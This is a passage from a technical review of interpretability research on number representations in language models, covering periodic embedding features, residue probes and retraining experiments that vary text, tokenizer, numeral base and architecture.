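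This also explains why the circle remains when the month pairs are deleted. The deletion always changes the same 144 entries, while the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words. When there are enough seasonal words, the deletion hardly affects the strongest eigenvectors.

### What the proof assumes

The proof for months requires exact translation symmetry and words at equal intervals. The circle appears in the first two components only if the slowest wave is also the strongest. The formulas for years also require exponential strengths and are exact only in the limit of very many years.

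The basic proof also assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but about half of its eigenvalues are negative in the Wikipedia data. Karkada and colleagues give a weaker assumption that still produces waves, but they say the mismatch explains why they usually mispredict the overall size of the shapes. Their predictions of the waves' frequencies and relative strengths are about right.

The embeddings must also have enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table, but those in practical models don't. The hidden-variable argument shows why a few strong waves can still survive in fewer dimensions.

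The largest gap in the theory is between word embeddings and language models, which also learn from word order and longer contexts. Karkada and colleagues point to evidence that language models learn simple correlations between tokens before more complicated ones. This makes it plausible that the same shapes appear in language models, but the researchers have not proved it.

### How far the theory reaches integers

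Karkada and colleagues mention the number line as another sequence with two ends, but they did not test integers, so applying the theory to the numbers 0 to 999 is an extrapolation.

The theory would apply directly only if M for two numbers depended only on the difference between them, so that 347 and 350 appeared together as often, relative to chance, as 47 and 50. Page ranges and numbered lists put nearby numbers together, and ordinary words could have the same effect as the seasonal words. "Teenager", for instance, is associated with 13 to 19, and "retirement" with numbers in the 60s. If nearby numbers have the strongest associations, the theory predicts a curve ordered by size, which would be a magnitude feature.

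The theory would not predict spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 if the association between numbers simply weakened with distance. That pattern favours the slowest waves, as it does for months. A spike at period 10 would require numbers that differ by a multiple of ten to be more strongly associated than numbers that differ by 9 or 11.

For example, suppose the numbers 0 to 999 form a ring with the strengths from the twelve-month example, plus an extra strength of 1 between numbers that are 10, 20 or 30 apart.

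| Eigenvalue at | Period 20 | Period 10 | Period 5 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths 3, 2, 1 | 8.42 | 6.85 | 2.62 | 1.00 |
| With extra strength at 10, 20 and 30 | 6.42 | 12.85 | 8.62 | 7.00 |

The slowest waves are still the strongest, with eigenvalues close to 15. A text with these associations would therefore produce both a number line and periodic features. People may not write this way, since they have little reason to mention 347 and 357 together.

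Rounding connects some numbers that are ten apart, such as 340 and 350, but it also breaks the symmetry, because 341 and 351, also ten apart, seldom appear together. If M stayed the same only when both numbers moved by ten, each eigenvector would be a wave multiplied by a pattern that repeats every ten numbers. Such patterns can contain periods 10, 5 and 2, so the broken symmetry could favour the periods that researchers find in models. But if multiples of ten were the only numbers that behaved differently, the pattern would separate numbers ending in 0 from the rest without separating those ending in 3 from those ending in 7.

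Storan and colleagues extend the theory to other symmetries, including those of musical chords, but their theorems don't cover this case either. The theorems require a symmetry that can turn any word in the set into any other, but steps of ten never lead from 340 to 341.

Falling frequency has a less obvious effect. M compares co-occurrence with what the two frequencies predict, so a steady decline in frequency preserves the symmetry if co-occurrence declines to match, but co-occurrence may not decline that way. If 5% of the occurrences of every number n had n + 1 nearby, co-occurrence would exceed chance by more for rarer numbers. With a decay exponent of 1, the ratio to chance would be ten times higher for 500 and 501 than for 50 and 51. The upper limit on M reduces the effect, since a ratio of 10 gives an M of 1.64 and a ratio of 100 gives 1.96, but the symmetry would still fail.

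The symmetry might hold better for ratios than for differences, in which case context alone would produce log compression. One could test this with Karkada and colleagues' Wikipedia table, at least for numbers common enough to be in its vocabulary.

Even if all this worked, the theory would be incomplete. It predicts no structure among numbers that co-occur only by chance, however much their frequencies differ. But Fu and colleagues found in their retraining experiments that frequencies alone are enough to produce Fourier spikes.

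### A count that nobody writes down

A model can also develop a magnitude feature for a quantity that never appears as a numeral. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, first published in October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model tracks the number of characters since the last line break, and its average hidden states for counts of 1 to 150 lie on a rippled curve, mostly within six dimensions. Attention heads in the first layers build this curve by adding up token lengths, and swapping the vector for one count with the vector for another changes whether the model breaks the line. Number frequency and decimal notation can't explain the curve, because the text contains no numerals for these counts. The model needs the count to predict the next token, and Gurnee and colleagues show that ripples arise when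 many distinguishable positions must fit into a few dimensions. The training text still seems to matter. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) found that Pythia-410M predicted 63.8% of line breaks correctly, compared with 19.7% for the much larger GPT-2-XL. They suggest that the models' training data contained different amounts of fixed-width text, which is plausible, but they did not test this by retraining either model.

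## Retraining on altered text, April 2026

Fu and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch many times, each time changing what it could learn about numbers. They first surveyed existing models, and the results show why methods that need less compute could not find the cause of the number features.

### Spikes in every model and in the counts

Fu and colleagues computed the Fourier spectrum of the number embeddings in nine released language models. Five are transformers: GPT-2, GPT-OSS, Llama 3, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3. The other four, Mamba, Falcon-Mamba, xLSTM and Kimi-Linear, replace all or much of the attention with a running summary of the text. All nine spectra have spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, as do those of GloVe and FastText, two older methods that learn one vector per word from the words around it. Unlike GloVe, FastText also uses fragments of a word's spelling, which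 gives it direct access to the digits.

They then applied the same transform to a list of how often each number token occurs in the training text. The result has the same spikes, although no model produced the list.

The title *Convergent Evolution* compares this to the way unrelated animals can develop similar traits in similar environments, as vertebrates and cephalopods did with eyes. For language models, the shared environment is human text. The survey covers many more designs than *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, which compared only transformers. But the survey does not include OLMo 2 32B, the model in which Kadlčík and colleagues found little of the wave pattern, so "universal" can only mean that Fu and colleagues found no exception among the models they tested.

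The survey weakens spikes as evidence that a model has learned anything about last digits, since the model could have copied the spikes from the counts. It does not overturn the evidence that models use periodic features. When Zhou and colleagues removed these features from a working model, its sums got worse, which would not happen if the features were only a by-product.

Released models also pass the stricter test. Fu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10 from the embeddings of eight models, ranging from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion). Kappa was at least 98.4% for all three divisors in every model. These models have both spikes and separable remainders, so comparing them can't show whether the two have the same cause.

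### Why a spike is not enough

Fu and colleagues proved that residues can't be separable without some power at the matching periods, but that a probe may do barely better than guessing however much power there is.

To see why, group the numbers 0 to N − 1 into T classes by their residue, where T divides N. Let μ_r be the average embedding of the class with residue r, and μ the average of all the embeddings. A linear probe works best when the class averages are far apart and the members of each class lie close to their own average. Two quantities measure this:

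Tr(S_B) = (1/T) · Σ |μ_r − μ|², summing over the T classes

Tr(S_W) = (1/N) · Σ |e(n) − μ_r|², summing over all N numbers, with r the residue of n

S_B and S_W are matrices that measure the between-class and within-class scatter in each direction. Their traces, written Tr, give the total over all directions.

Now let Φ_T be the total power at the frequencies 1/T, 2/T and so on up to (T − 1)/T. A wave with one of these frequencies repeats every T numbers, so it has the same value at every member of a class. When the transform multiplies the embeddings by the wave and adds them up, differences within a class have no effect, and only the class averages matter. The exact relation is

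Tr(S_B) = Φ_T / N

The power at all the other non-zero frequencies, divided by N, is Tr(S_W). The spectrum therefore splits the total variation among the embeddings into variation between classes and variation within them.

If Φ_T is zero, all the class averages coincide. Fu and colleagues' proof then rules out probes that rely on differences between those averages, but their conclusion that no linear probe can beat chance is slightly too strong. Suppose each embedding is a single number, and the even numbers take the values −1, −1 and 2 in rotation while the odd numbers take 1, 1 and −2. Both classes average 0, so there is no power at period 2, but a probe that answers "even" for negative values and "odd" for positive ones is right two thirds of the time. This exception matters little in practice, since all the models in the survey have spikes.

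The other half of the theorem is more important here, and one formula is enough to prove it. Give each number from 0 to 999 a single coordinate:

e(n) = A · (n mod 10) + B · floor(n/10)

Here floor(n/10) is n without its last digit, so it is 34 for 347. A sets the spacing between last digits, and B sets the spacing between tens. If A is 5 and B is 0.03, the numbers ending in 7 run from 35 to 37.97 and those ending in 8 run from 40 to 42.97. Each last digit has its own stretch of the line, so a linear classifier can identify all ten.

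If B is 50, then 347 moves to 1,735, 348 to 1,740 and 357 to 1,785. The last digits cycle from 0 to 9 a hundred times along the line, but a linear classifier can give each digit only one interval. It gets one number in ten right within any complete cycle and can gain at most one more at each of the nine boundaries between intervals. It can therefore get at most 109 of the 1,000 numbers right, or 10.9%.

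| | B = 0.03 | B = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Power Φ₁₀ | 206,250 | 206,250 |
| Between-class scatter | 206.25 | 206.25 |
| Within-class scatter | 0.75 | 2,083,125 |
| Best possible accuracy | 100% | 10.9% |

The power at period 10 and its harmonics is identical in the two cases. But with B at 50 the formula reduces to e(n) = 5n, an ordinary number line, and the neighbouring frequencies have almost as much power as period 10, so a plot would show no visible peak. Fu and colleagues also plot a better example, with B at 31. The power at period 10 is then about 2.6 times that of its neighbours, which produces a clear spike, but the best possible accuracy is still only about 11%.

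The example depends on both terms sharing one coordinate. If the last digit had its own coordinate, a probe could use only that coordinate and always be right, however large B was.

A probe also does poorly, for a different reason, on the counts from the rounding example, in which each number from 0 to 999 occurs once and multiples of ten occur five times. These counts have a power of 160 at each of nine frequencies, so Φ₁₀ is 1,440 and the between-class scatter is 1.44. The class averages give the same result. The average is 5 for numbers ending in 0 and 1 for each of the other nine classes, so the mean is 1.4 and the scatter is (3.6² + 9 × 0.4²)/10 = 1.44. There is no within-class scatter, because all numbers with the same last digit have the same count. But a probe can't distinguish the nine classes that share a value of 1, so its accuracy is at most 20%, a kappa of about 11%.

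A probe can fail because the variation within classes is much larger than the differences between them, or because several classes share the same average. Real counts have both problems. The number 10 is far more common than 910, although both are round, and people favour 0 and 5 as last digits but have little reason to prefer 3 to 7. Fu and colleagues found that probes on the real counts performed near chance.

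Embeddings with 1,024 coordinates give a probe more room. The class averages then only need to differ in some direction in which the members of a class vary little. Take the direction with the highest ratio of between-class to within-class variance. Fu and colleagues prove that this ratio lies between

Φ_T / (N · (T − 1) · λ_max) and Φ_T / (N · λ_min)

where λ_max and λ_min are the within-class variances in the directions where the classes are most and least spread out. If λ_max is a thousand times λ_min and T is 10, the upper limit is 9,000 times the lower one. The spectrum alone therefore says very little about how well a probe will do. In one LSTM, for instance, the power at period 10 was higher than in a transformer trained on the same text, but this ratio was about a hundred times lower. Even a high ratio guarantees only that some classes stand apart. In the rounding example it is infinite,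 because the within-class variance is zero.

### The training runs

For the main experiments, Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with about 300 million parameters. Training took one pass over a sample of about 10 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The model processed up to 1,024 tokens at a time and used the Llama 3 tokenizer, which has a single token for each number from 0 to 999. After training, they computed the spectrum of the 1,000 number embeddings and trained linear probes on them.

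Scoring the probes on numbers held out from their training is essential because, with 1,024 coordinates and only 1,000 numbers, a linear classifier can almost always fit any labelling of the numbers it was trained on, even a random one.

On the original text, the model's kappa was 96.1% for odd and even, 85.4% for the last digit, and 63.5% for the remainder on division by 5. The last digit determines the remainder for 5, but a linear probe can't read that remainder from the circle of period 10. For example, 2 and 7 leave the same remainder but lie on opposite sides of that circle, so a weighted sum that raises the score for one lowers it for the other. The probe needs the circle of period 5, which was probably less clean in the small model. For the remainder on division by 4, kappa was 34.9%, barely above the 33% that a probe would get by using only odd and even and being right half the time.

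Fu and colleagues then trained new models under four kinds of restriction. Two of them leave the text unchanged and limit what the model can see.

To limit how many numbers the model could use at once, Fu and colleagues split each 1,024-token sequence into segments with at most 8, 2 or 1 number tokens, placing each boundary midway between two numbers. They blocked attention across boundaries, restarted the position count in each segment, and did not train the model on predictions across a boundary. Numbers and words in the same segment could still influence each other.

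To shorten the context, they cut each sequence into independent pieces of 64, 8, 4 or 2 tokens. From 2-token pieces, the model can learn only which token tends to follow which.

The other two restrictions change the numbers and leave every word in place.

*Swapped numbers.* The researchers collected all the number tokens in the training text into one stream. They then replaced the numbers in each sequence with the same count of consecutive numbers from a random place in the stream, keeping them in order. A passage about a battle in 1815 might then contain numbers from a recipe.

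*Redrawn numbers.* They replaced each number token separately with a random one, drawn according to how often each number token appears in the whole text. This removes any relation between a number and the words or other numbers around it.

| Training condition | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original text, 1,024 tokens of context | 85.4% |
| At most 8 numbers in view | 77.2% |
| At most 2 numbers in view | 53.0% |
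| At most 1 number in view | 45.0% |
| 64 tokens of context | 72.0% |
| 8 tokens of context | 51.7% |
| 4 tokens of context | 47.3% |
| 2 tokens of context | 40.3% |
| Numbers swapped between documents | 28.8% |
| Numbers redrawn by frequency alone | Chance |

A kappa of 85.4% means the probe identified the last digit of about 87% of the numbers, and a kappa of 28.8% means about 36%. Differences of a few points may be noise, because there are only 1,000 numbers for training and testing a probe. The spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 remained in every condition, and Fu and colleagues report no noticeable change in the spectrum.

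### Frequency is enough for spikes

The model trained on redrawn numbers gives the clearest result. Its training text contained no information about any number except how common it was. The embeddings still had the spikes, but the probes did no better than guessing.

There is a simple reason why the spikes survive. The models use one vector, e(n), both to read the number n and to predict it. When the model predicts the next token, it computes a vector h from the text so far, and the probability it gives to n is proportional to exp(h · e(n)). In the redrawn text, the best prediction for which number comes next is always the overall frequency p(n). Training therefore pushes the embeddings towards

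h · e(n) = log p(n) + constant

with the same constant for all numbers. One direction in the embeddings has to follow the logarithm of frequency, and it inherits whatever periodic pattern the frequencies have. Nothing in the text gives the model a reason to distinguish 341 from 343 in any other way, because the words after a number no longer depend on which number it is. So the model is in much the same position as the rounding example, with one informative coordinate that can't identify most last digits.

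This shows that number frequency is sufficient for spikes, but not that it is necessary, because every condition preserved the frequencies. Limiting attention doesn't change the text, and both swapping and redrawing take numbers from the same overall distribution. If frequency causes spikes, we should expect them to survive in all of these conditions, but none of them tests whether spikes would also appear without an uneven distribution.

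The class averages in the original model could almost certainly differ because of context, since its residues are separable and the model trained on redrawn numbers shows that frequency alone doesn't achieve this. If they do, the identity Tr(S_B) = Φ_T / N means that context also adds power at the corresponding periods. Fu and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that the spikes reflect the statistics of the training data, "not learned structure". That is a fair description of the model trained on redrawn numbers, but some of the power in the original model must come from what it learned about context.

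The experiment also doesn't show which human habit makes the frequencies uneven. Redrawing preserves the excess of round numbers, along with the frequent years, clock times and days of the month. It also preserves the effects of tokenization, which splits any number above 999 into several tokens, each adding to the count of some smaller number. Rounding probably contributes most to the spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, since rounding to tens would produce all three on its own. To test this, one could redraw the numbers from a smooth curve, with count(n) proportional to n^(−a), and check whether the spikes disappear.

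The redrawing method would not work for testing whether context depends on uneven frequencies, because it also destroys the context. Researchers could instead select passages so that numbers with different last digits appear about equally often, much as Chan and colleagues did with countries. But this could also change the mix of topics, since passages with many numbers like 347 are probably about different things from passages with many numbers like 350.

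### Words and neighbouring numbers

Separable residues require context, and the remaining conditions show that several kinds of context contribute. The words around a number matter a great deal. Swapping numbers between documents removes the link between a number and those words, and kappa falls from 85.4% to 28.8%, the largest drop in any condition except redrawing.

The order in which the numbers appear relative to one another must account for most of what is left. Numbered lists, page ranges and tables put related numbers close together, and the replacement sequences preserve that closeness. They may also preserve some decimal notation, because the tokens of a long number stay next to each other.

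When the context contains at most one number, the model can use the surrounding words but no other numbers. Kappa is 45.0% for the last digit and 85.9% for odd versus even. This is good evidence that ordinary words carry information about last digits, and that a model can learn that information without two numbers ever appearing together.

The result also fits the theory of Karkada and colleagues, who still found a circle of months after deleting the month pairs. Fu and colleagues ran a similar test on numbers by limiting the model to one number in view, with the advantage that they retrained the model. But the result does not confirm the theory in detail, because the theory requires associations that depend only on the distance between numbers, and no one has shown that words are associated with 347 and 357 in that way.

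Fu and colleagues do not identify the words responsible, but English ordinals are one plausible candidate. Numbers ending in 1, 2 and 3 take "st", "nd" and "rd", except those ending in 11, 12 or 13, which take "th" like all other numbers. If ordinals were the only clue, a probe could recognise the digits 1, 2 and 3 but would have to guess among the other seven, for an accuracy of about 40% and a kappa of about 33%. But ordinals above 31 are rare outside lists and anniversaries, so they can't help much with numbers like 347. Words for approximation, such as "about", could help separate 0 and 5 from the other digits. Possible clues to whether a number is odd or even include house numbers and events held every two years.

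Many of the clues, whatever they are, are right next to the number. With only two tokens of context, the model reached a kappa of 40.3%, nearly half of the original figure. This may be an underestimate, because the model can predict only the second token of each two-token piece and so trains on about half as many predictions. Kappa rose steadily with longer contexts, and going from 64 tokens to 1,024 still added 13 points. It is surprising that such distant text helps identify a last digit. One possible explanation is that long documents contain more numbers to compare, such as the entries of a table or the headings of a numbered list.

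Access to other numbers seems to help. Kappa rises from 45.0% with a limit of one number to 53.0% with two and 77.2% with eight. Fu and colleagues call this cross-number interaction and treat it as a source of information separate from the words.

That is probably right, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because limiting the numbers in a segment also limits the words. Each segment has to end before the next number that would exceed the limit, so in a passage with a number every ten tokens, a segment with one number is only about ten tokens long. The model with eight tokens of context did slightly better (51.7%), and its context included neighbouring numbers whenever they were close enough. Some of the 40-point gap between one number per segment and the original text must therefore come from the loss of more distant words. A fairer control would cut the text at random places into segments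 of the same lengths.

The limit also applies to number tokens, not whole numbers. The tokenizer splits 1994 into two tokens, so when the context is limited to one number token, it never includes both. Part of what Fu and colleagues count as interaction between numbers is therefore interaction between the tokens of a single long number. Learning that 1994 follows 1993 in a list of dates is a different cause from learning how decimal notation works, and the experiments don't show how much each contributes.

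Swapping is imperfect for the opposite reason. It preserves the order of the numbers but not the distances between them. Two numbers that were side by side in a table can end up paragraphs apart, and the two tokens of 1994 can end up in different sentences. The words also become misleading because they now appear with the wrong numbers. The 28.8% figure therefore probably understates what a model could learn from number sequences alone.

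Removing the words lowers the probe's score by 57 points, and removing the other numbers lowers it by 40. These drops add up to more than the original 85, so they can't be treated as shares of a total. The two kinds of information may partly depend on each other. A phrase such as "pages 340 to 347" involves both the word and the pair of numbers, so removing either would disrupt it. The evidence indicates that either kind alone is enough for a probe to do well above chance, but not to reach the original score.

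Fu and colleagues also trained two older kinds of word embedding on the same text. PPMI, which records how much more often than chance two words appear near each other, reached a kappa of 27.1%, and word2vec reached 29.3%. Simple co-occurrence therefore produces some separability without a language model. The transformer did better than either method even when its context was limited to one number or two tokens. One reason may be that the older methods usually ignore word order, while a language model learns that "th" comes after a number and "page" before it.

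### How the features develop during training

Fu and colleagues tracked the power Φ_T and the probe's accuracy throughout training on the original text, for periods 2, 5 and 10. Both rose smoothly from the start, without the sudden jump that Nanda and colleagues saw in a network that memorised its sums long before it learned the general rule.

Fu and colleagues attribute this to the training data. A network trained repeatedly on the same few thousand sums can memorise them first. In a single pass through 10 billion tokens, however, numbers keep appearing in new contexts, so memorising helps little and every passage adds slightly to what the model has learned about each number. This explanation is reasonable, but the two experiments differ in so many other ways that it remains a guess.

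The smooth curves don't show whether the effect of frequency comes before that of context. Φ_T adds together the power from both, so it could rise smoothly even if frequency produced the spikes first and context then made them larger. That order is plausible, since a token's frequency is simpler to learn than its relation to other tokens. Comparing the curve with that of the model trained on redrawn numbers would help separate the two effects, because any difference in power would come from context.

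Other researchers could do part of this without training anything. deqing's model card *convergent llama 300M muon isolate*, for one of the models with limited attention, lists checkpoints saved from 200 million tokens up to the end of training at about 9.4 billion. They could use such checkpoints to test whether common numbers develop a readable last digit before rare ones. This should happen if context is the source, because a number that appears ten times as often also appears in about ten times as many contexts.

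It is also unclear how far the small model's learning had progressed when training ended. Its kappa of 85.4% for the last digit is well below the 99.9% of the original GPT-2, which has fewer than half as many parameters. One reason may be that GPT-2 has single tokens for only 819 of the numbers from 0 to 999. Its tokenizer assigns tokens to frequent strings, so the missing numbers are mostly rare ones, for which a model has the fewest examples. If the small model was still learning, some of the differences between the training conditions might shrink with more text. A model with two tokens of context, for example, might only need more training to learn the same patterns. More text would not change the result for redrawn numbers, because a model trained on them could not learn about context from any amount of text.

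### Learning to add afterwards

Fu and colleagues also tested whether separable residues help by training models further on addition. They report that the models with separable features learned it faster. One would expect this, since a model that can already extract the last digits of 347 and 185 has less to learn to work out that their sum ends in 2. The result agrees with that of Zhou and colleagues, whose small GPT-2 could add perfectly only after they gave it embeddings from a pretrained model.

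Both results are limited as evidence of what the features do, because a model with less separable residues usually differs in other ways too. For example, a model trained on swapped numbers has had less chance to learn which numbers are large, and the number line also matters for addition. To test whether the residues make the difference, researchers could remove only the waves with periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2 from the number embeddings of the model trained on the original text, and compare how quickly that model learns to add with and without them.

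## Numeral base, notation, tokenizer and network

The language models retrained on altered text were all transformers with the same tokenizer and optimizer, and the numbers in their text were all in decimal, so those runs can't show how much any of these choices matters. Fu and colleagues varied them separately. To study the base and the tokenizer, they trained networks only on sums, with no human text.

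### Sums in base 10, 15 and 16

The networks were transformers with about 300 million parameters, like those trained on text, and started from random weights. Each training example had the form a + b = c, and the network was trained only to predict the answer. The examples contained no words, prices or dates, and nobody had rounded the numbers. The only human conventions left were how the numbers were written and how they were split into tokens.

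Fu and colleagues wrote sums of up to six digits in three bases, then tested which remainders they could recover from the number embeddings with a linear probe.

| Base | Remainders the probe could read |
|---|---|
| 10 | On division by 2, 5 and 10 |
| 15 | On division by 3, 5 and 15 |
| 16 | None |

The probes were perfect in bases 10 and 15. Addition is the same operation in every base, so the change in periods from 2, 5 and 10 to 3, 5 and 15 must come from how the numbers were written. This is good evidence that the base can determine which periodic features a network learns.

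Fu and colleagues explain the pattern with the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that if two numbers have no common factor, the remainders on division by each of them determine the remainder on division by their product. For example, the last digit of 7 + 5 is the sum's remainder on division by 10, which is 2 × 5. The sum is even because 7 and 5 are both odd. On division by 5, 7 leaves 2 and 5 leaves 0, so the sum leaves 2. The only digit that is even and leaves 2 on division by 5 is 2, so that is the last digit. A network can therefore split one problem with ten possible answers into two smaller problems. The same works for 15, which is 3 × 5, but not for 16, which is a power of 2. For example, 3 and 11 leave different remainders on division by 16 but the same remainders on division by 2, 4 and 8.

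This explains why a network might not split the base-16 problem, but not why it would learn no remainders at all. In base 16, the number 347 is written 15B, where B stands for 11. The last digit gives the remainders on division by 2, 4, 8 and 16, just as the final 7 in decimal gives the remainders for 2, 5 and 10. The network could have treated the last digit as a single problem and placed it on a circle of 16 points, from which a probe could read n mod 16. Nanda and colleagues' network did something similar for addition mod 113, even though 113 is prime and has no smaller factors to use.

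The base-16 network may have failed to learn addition. Fu and colleagues write that it "learns no better than random guessing", which presumably refers to the probes. But if the network couldn't add either, we can conclude little about base 16 from its lack of features. It would also help to know how they split the base-15 and base-16 numbers into tokens, since tokenization made a large difference in their other experiments.

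Three bases are too few to test the explanation. It predicts separable remainders in bases 6, 12 and 14, which have coprime factors, but not in bases 7, 8, 9 and 11, which don't. Finding separable remainders even once in base 8 would refute it.

### Blocks of three digits

In another set of runs, Fu and colleagues used the Llama 3 tokenizer, with its blocks of up to three digits, on sums of numbers with one to nine digits, such as

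408,215,347 + 391,120,785 = 799,336,132

The right-hand blocks add up to 347 + 785 = 1,132. The network has to output 132 and carry 1. The middle block is 215 + 120 + 1 = 336, and the left-hand block is 408 + 391 = 799. In general, each block of the answer is

cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + γᵢ) mod 1000

where γᵢ is the carry, either 0 or 1. So the network has to compute remainders even though no one asked for any. It also needs sizes, because it writes the answer from left to right and must know whether 347 + 785 exceeds 999 before it writes the middle block.

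For comparison, they trained networks on all sums a + b of at most 999, so that every number was a single token and no answer wrapped round. There are about 500,000 such sums, and each network was trained on each one roughly 1,000 times. Fu and colleagues point out that these examples would be identical if the task were addition mod 1111. Periods 2, 5 and 10 would not help a network that computed the sums that way, since 1111 is 11 × 101.

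Each kind of network was trained with two optimizers, AdamW and Muon, and two random seeds, which set the starting weights. On the nine-digit sums, every run ended with sharp spikes at the expected periods and a kappa near 100% for 2, 5 and 10. A different probe, which projects the embeddings onto a circle, identified the last digit of 84% of numbers.

On the single-token sums, the results depended on the optimizer and the seed, and kappa stayed near chance for every divisor. The circular probe was right for 11% of numbers. The networks trained with Muon had spikes, but at frequencies unrelated to 2, 5 and 10. With AdamW, the network trained from one seed memorised its training sums and then abruptly learned to answer new ones after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, but the network trained from the other seed never learned to answer new ones.

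The AdamW network that succeeded learned to add without readable remainders, much as Zhou and colleagues' GPT-2-XL had after 500 passes through its data. The AdamW network trained for twice as many passes and still did not develop the features, so short training is probably not the main reason they were missing.

But the two tasks also differ in size. A network can easily memorise 500,000 sums, but there are too many nine-digit sums to memorise. Fu and colleagues therefore also trained networks on six-digit addition with two tokenizers. One split numbers into three-digit blocks, and the other gave most numbers a single token. The network with three-digit blocks developed the spikes and separable remainders, and the other developed neither.

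This is strong evidence that the tokenizer matters, since the sums were the same, but it doesn't prove that the wrapping at 1000 is the reason. The network may instead have had too few examples of each number to learn anything precise about it. A tokenizer with a token for every six-digit number needs about a million tokens, so each one appears in training far less often than each of the thousand three-digit blocks. With 1,024 coordinates per token, the embeddings alone would take about a billion weights, three times as many as the whole main model.

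### From 1000 to 2, 5 and 10

It is also unclear why sums mod 1000 should favour periods 2, 5 and 10. Fu and colleagues argue that the networks use the same vector to read a number and to predict it, so the need to predict remainders shapes the embeddings directly. They say this creates high power Φ₁₀₀₀, and hence some power at every period that divides 1000. But high Φ₁₀₀₀ doesn't imply power at every such period. When there are 1,000 embeddings, Φ₁₀₀₀ is the total power at all non-zero frequencies, so it is high for any thousand vectors that differ enough from one another. The Chinese remainder theorem doesn't justify the inference either, because it splits 1000 into 8 and 125.

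One possible reason is that, unlike in addition mod 113, some circles are easier to use than others. With 1000 numbers, a circle of period 2 has only two distinct positions and one of period 10 has ten, while neighbouring numbers on a circle of period 1000 are 0.36° apart. Circles with fewer positions tolerate more noise because the positions are further apart. However, this argument would also favour periods 4 and 8.

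The direction in which the tokenizer cuts could be a better explanation. The formula for cᵢ assumes that blocks line up from the right, as they do when all the numbers have nine digits. But a tokenizer that cuts from the left, as GPT-4's does, turns 1347 + 785 = 2132 into

134, 7 + 785 = 213, 2

To output the final 2, the network has to add the last digits of 7 and 785 and take the remainder after dividing by 10. Every answer of four or seven digits ends in a single-digit block like this. If the training numbers were cut this way, training on addition would favor embeddings of three-digit blocks from which the last digit can be read. Training one network on numbers cut from the left and another on numbers cut from the right would test this.

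Arithmetic is therefore a possible source of separable remainders in language models, whose training text contains sums with long numbers. It isn't the only source, because the model that Fu and colleagues limited to one number token at a time could never process a whole sum, yet probes on its embeddings still did well above chance. Removing all the sums from a collection of text and retraining would show how much they contribute.

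Single-token numbers also don't prevent a model from working with digits. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identified separate circuits for different digit positions in simple arithmetic, and confirmed by intervention that they affect the answer. *Close enough?* (2026) notes that models can have such circuits for units, tens and hundreds even when 347 is one token, as it is in Llama 3 8B.

### Transformers, linear RNNs and the LSTM

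The choice of network matters even when the text and tokenizer stay the same. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer, two linear recurrent networks (Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2) and an LSTM on the same unaltered text. A linear recurrent network keeps a running summary, as an LSTM does, but its updates are simpler and can be computed in parallel. The table gives kappa for the last digit.

| Network | Muon | AdamW |
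|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| LSTM | – | Near chance |

All the networks had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, and the LSTM's were more prominent than the transformer's. The LSTM's spectrum closely resembled that of the raw number counts, and Fu and colleagues suggest that its embeddings captured little about numbers beyond how often they appear. So the LSTM was much like the transformer trained on redrawn numbers, even though the LSTM's training text had all the usual context.

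Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 did well without attention, so attention is not essential. The LSTM did poorly, but not because of its depth, since a version with 4 layers instead of 12 did no better. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, raised the 12-layer LSTM's kappa from chance to 85% for odd versus even and 39% for the last digit. The variance among numbers with the same last digit also became more even across directions, with the ratio of the largest to the smallest falling from 8,569 to 1,048.

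Residual connections probably help because they give the embeddings a more direct route to the output, so training can use prediction errors to correct the embeddings more effectively. If so, the LSTM's problem was mainly in training. The much simpler word2vec did better on the same text, which also suggests the plain LSTM failed to use information that was easy to find.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the LSTM. Outside its embeddings it had 101 million weights, compared with 185 to 189 million in the other networks, and it was the only one trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. If it was also worse at predicting text, its poor number features may just reflect that general weakness. The probes also read only the embeddings, so they would have missed any last digits the LSTM computed in later layers.

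The effect of the optimizer depended on the network. AdamW adjusts the step size for each weight separately, while Muon adjusts each weight matrix as a whole to keep a few directions from dominating the update. Muon raised kappa by 13 points in the transformer and 8 points in Gated DeltaNet but lowered it by 3 points in Mamba-2, though that drop could easily be noise. In the runs labelled Muon, AdamW still trained the embeddings, and Muon trained only the other weight matrices. Any benefit to the embeddings must therefore have come indirectly, through the layers that use them.

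For the last digit, switching the transformer's optimizer made about as much difference as cutting its context from 1,024 tokens to 64. But changing the optimizer or the network did not move the spikes away from 2, 5 and 10. In models trained on text, these choices affect how readable a remainder becomes, but there is no sign that they determine which remainders a model favours.

### Remainders on division by 3, 7 and 9

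Fu and colleagues tested whether base ten fully explains the number features. If it does, models should represent remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 well and those for 3, 7 and 9 badly. They ran the test on the same eight released models whose kappa was at least 98.4% for 2, 5 and 10.

| Model | Parameters | 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M | −3.5% | 64.5% | −9.4% | 36.9% | −6.9% |
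| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.3B | 34.3% | 95.7% | −7.1% | 29.9% | −2.9% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | −10.4% | 77.6% | −12.8% | 32.0% | −8.7% |
| Mamba-2.8B | 2.8B | 99.4% | 96.8% | 5.7% | 49.5% | 30.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2B | 73.7% | 98.8% | −10.1% | 53.6% | −1.1% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 7B | 48.5% | 84.0% | −8.1% | 41.4% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8B | 99.8% | 82.0% | −10.2% | 54.5% | 10.5% |
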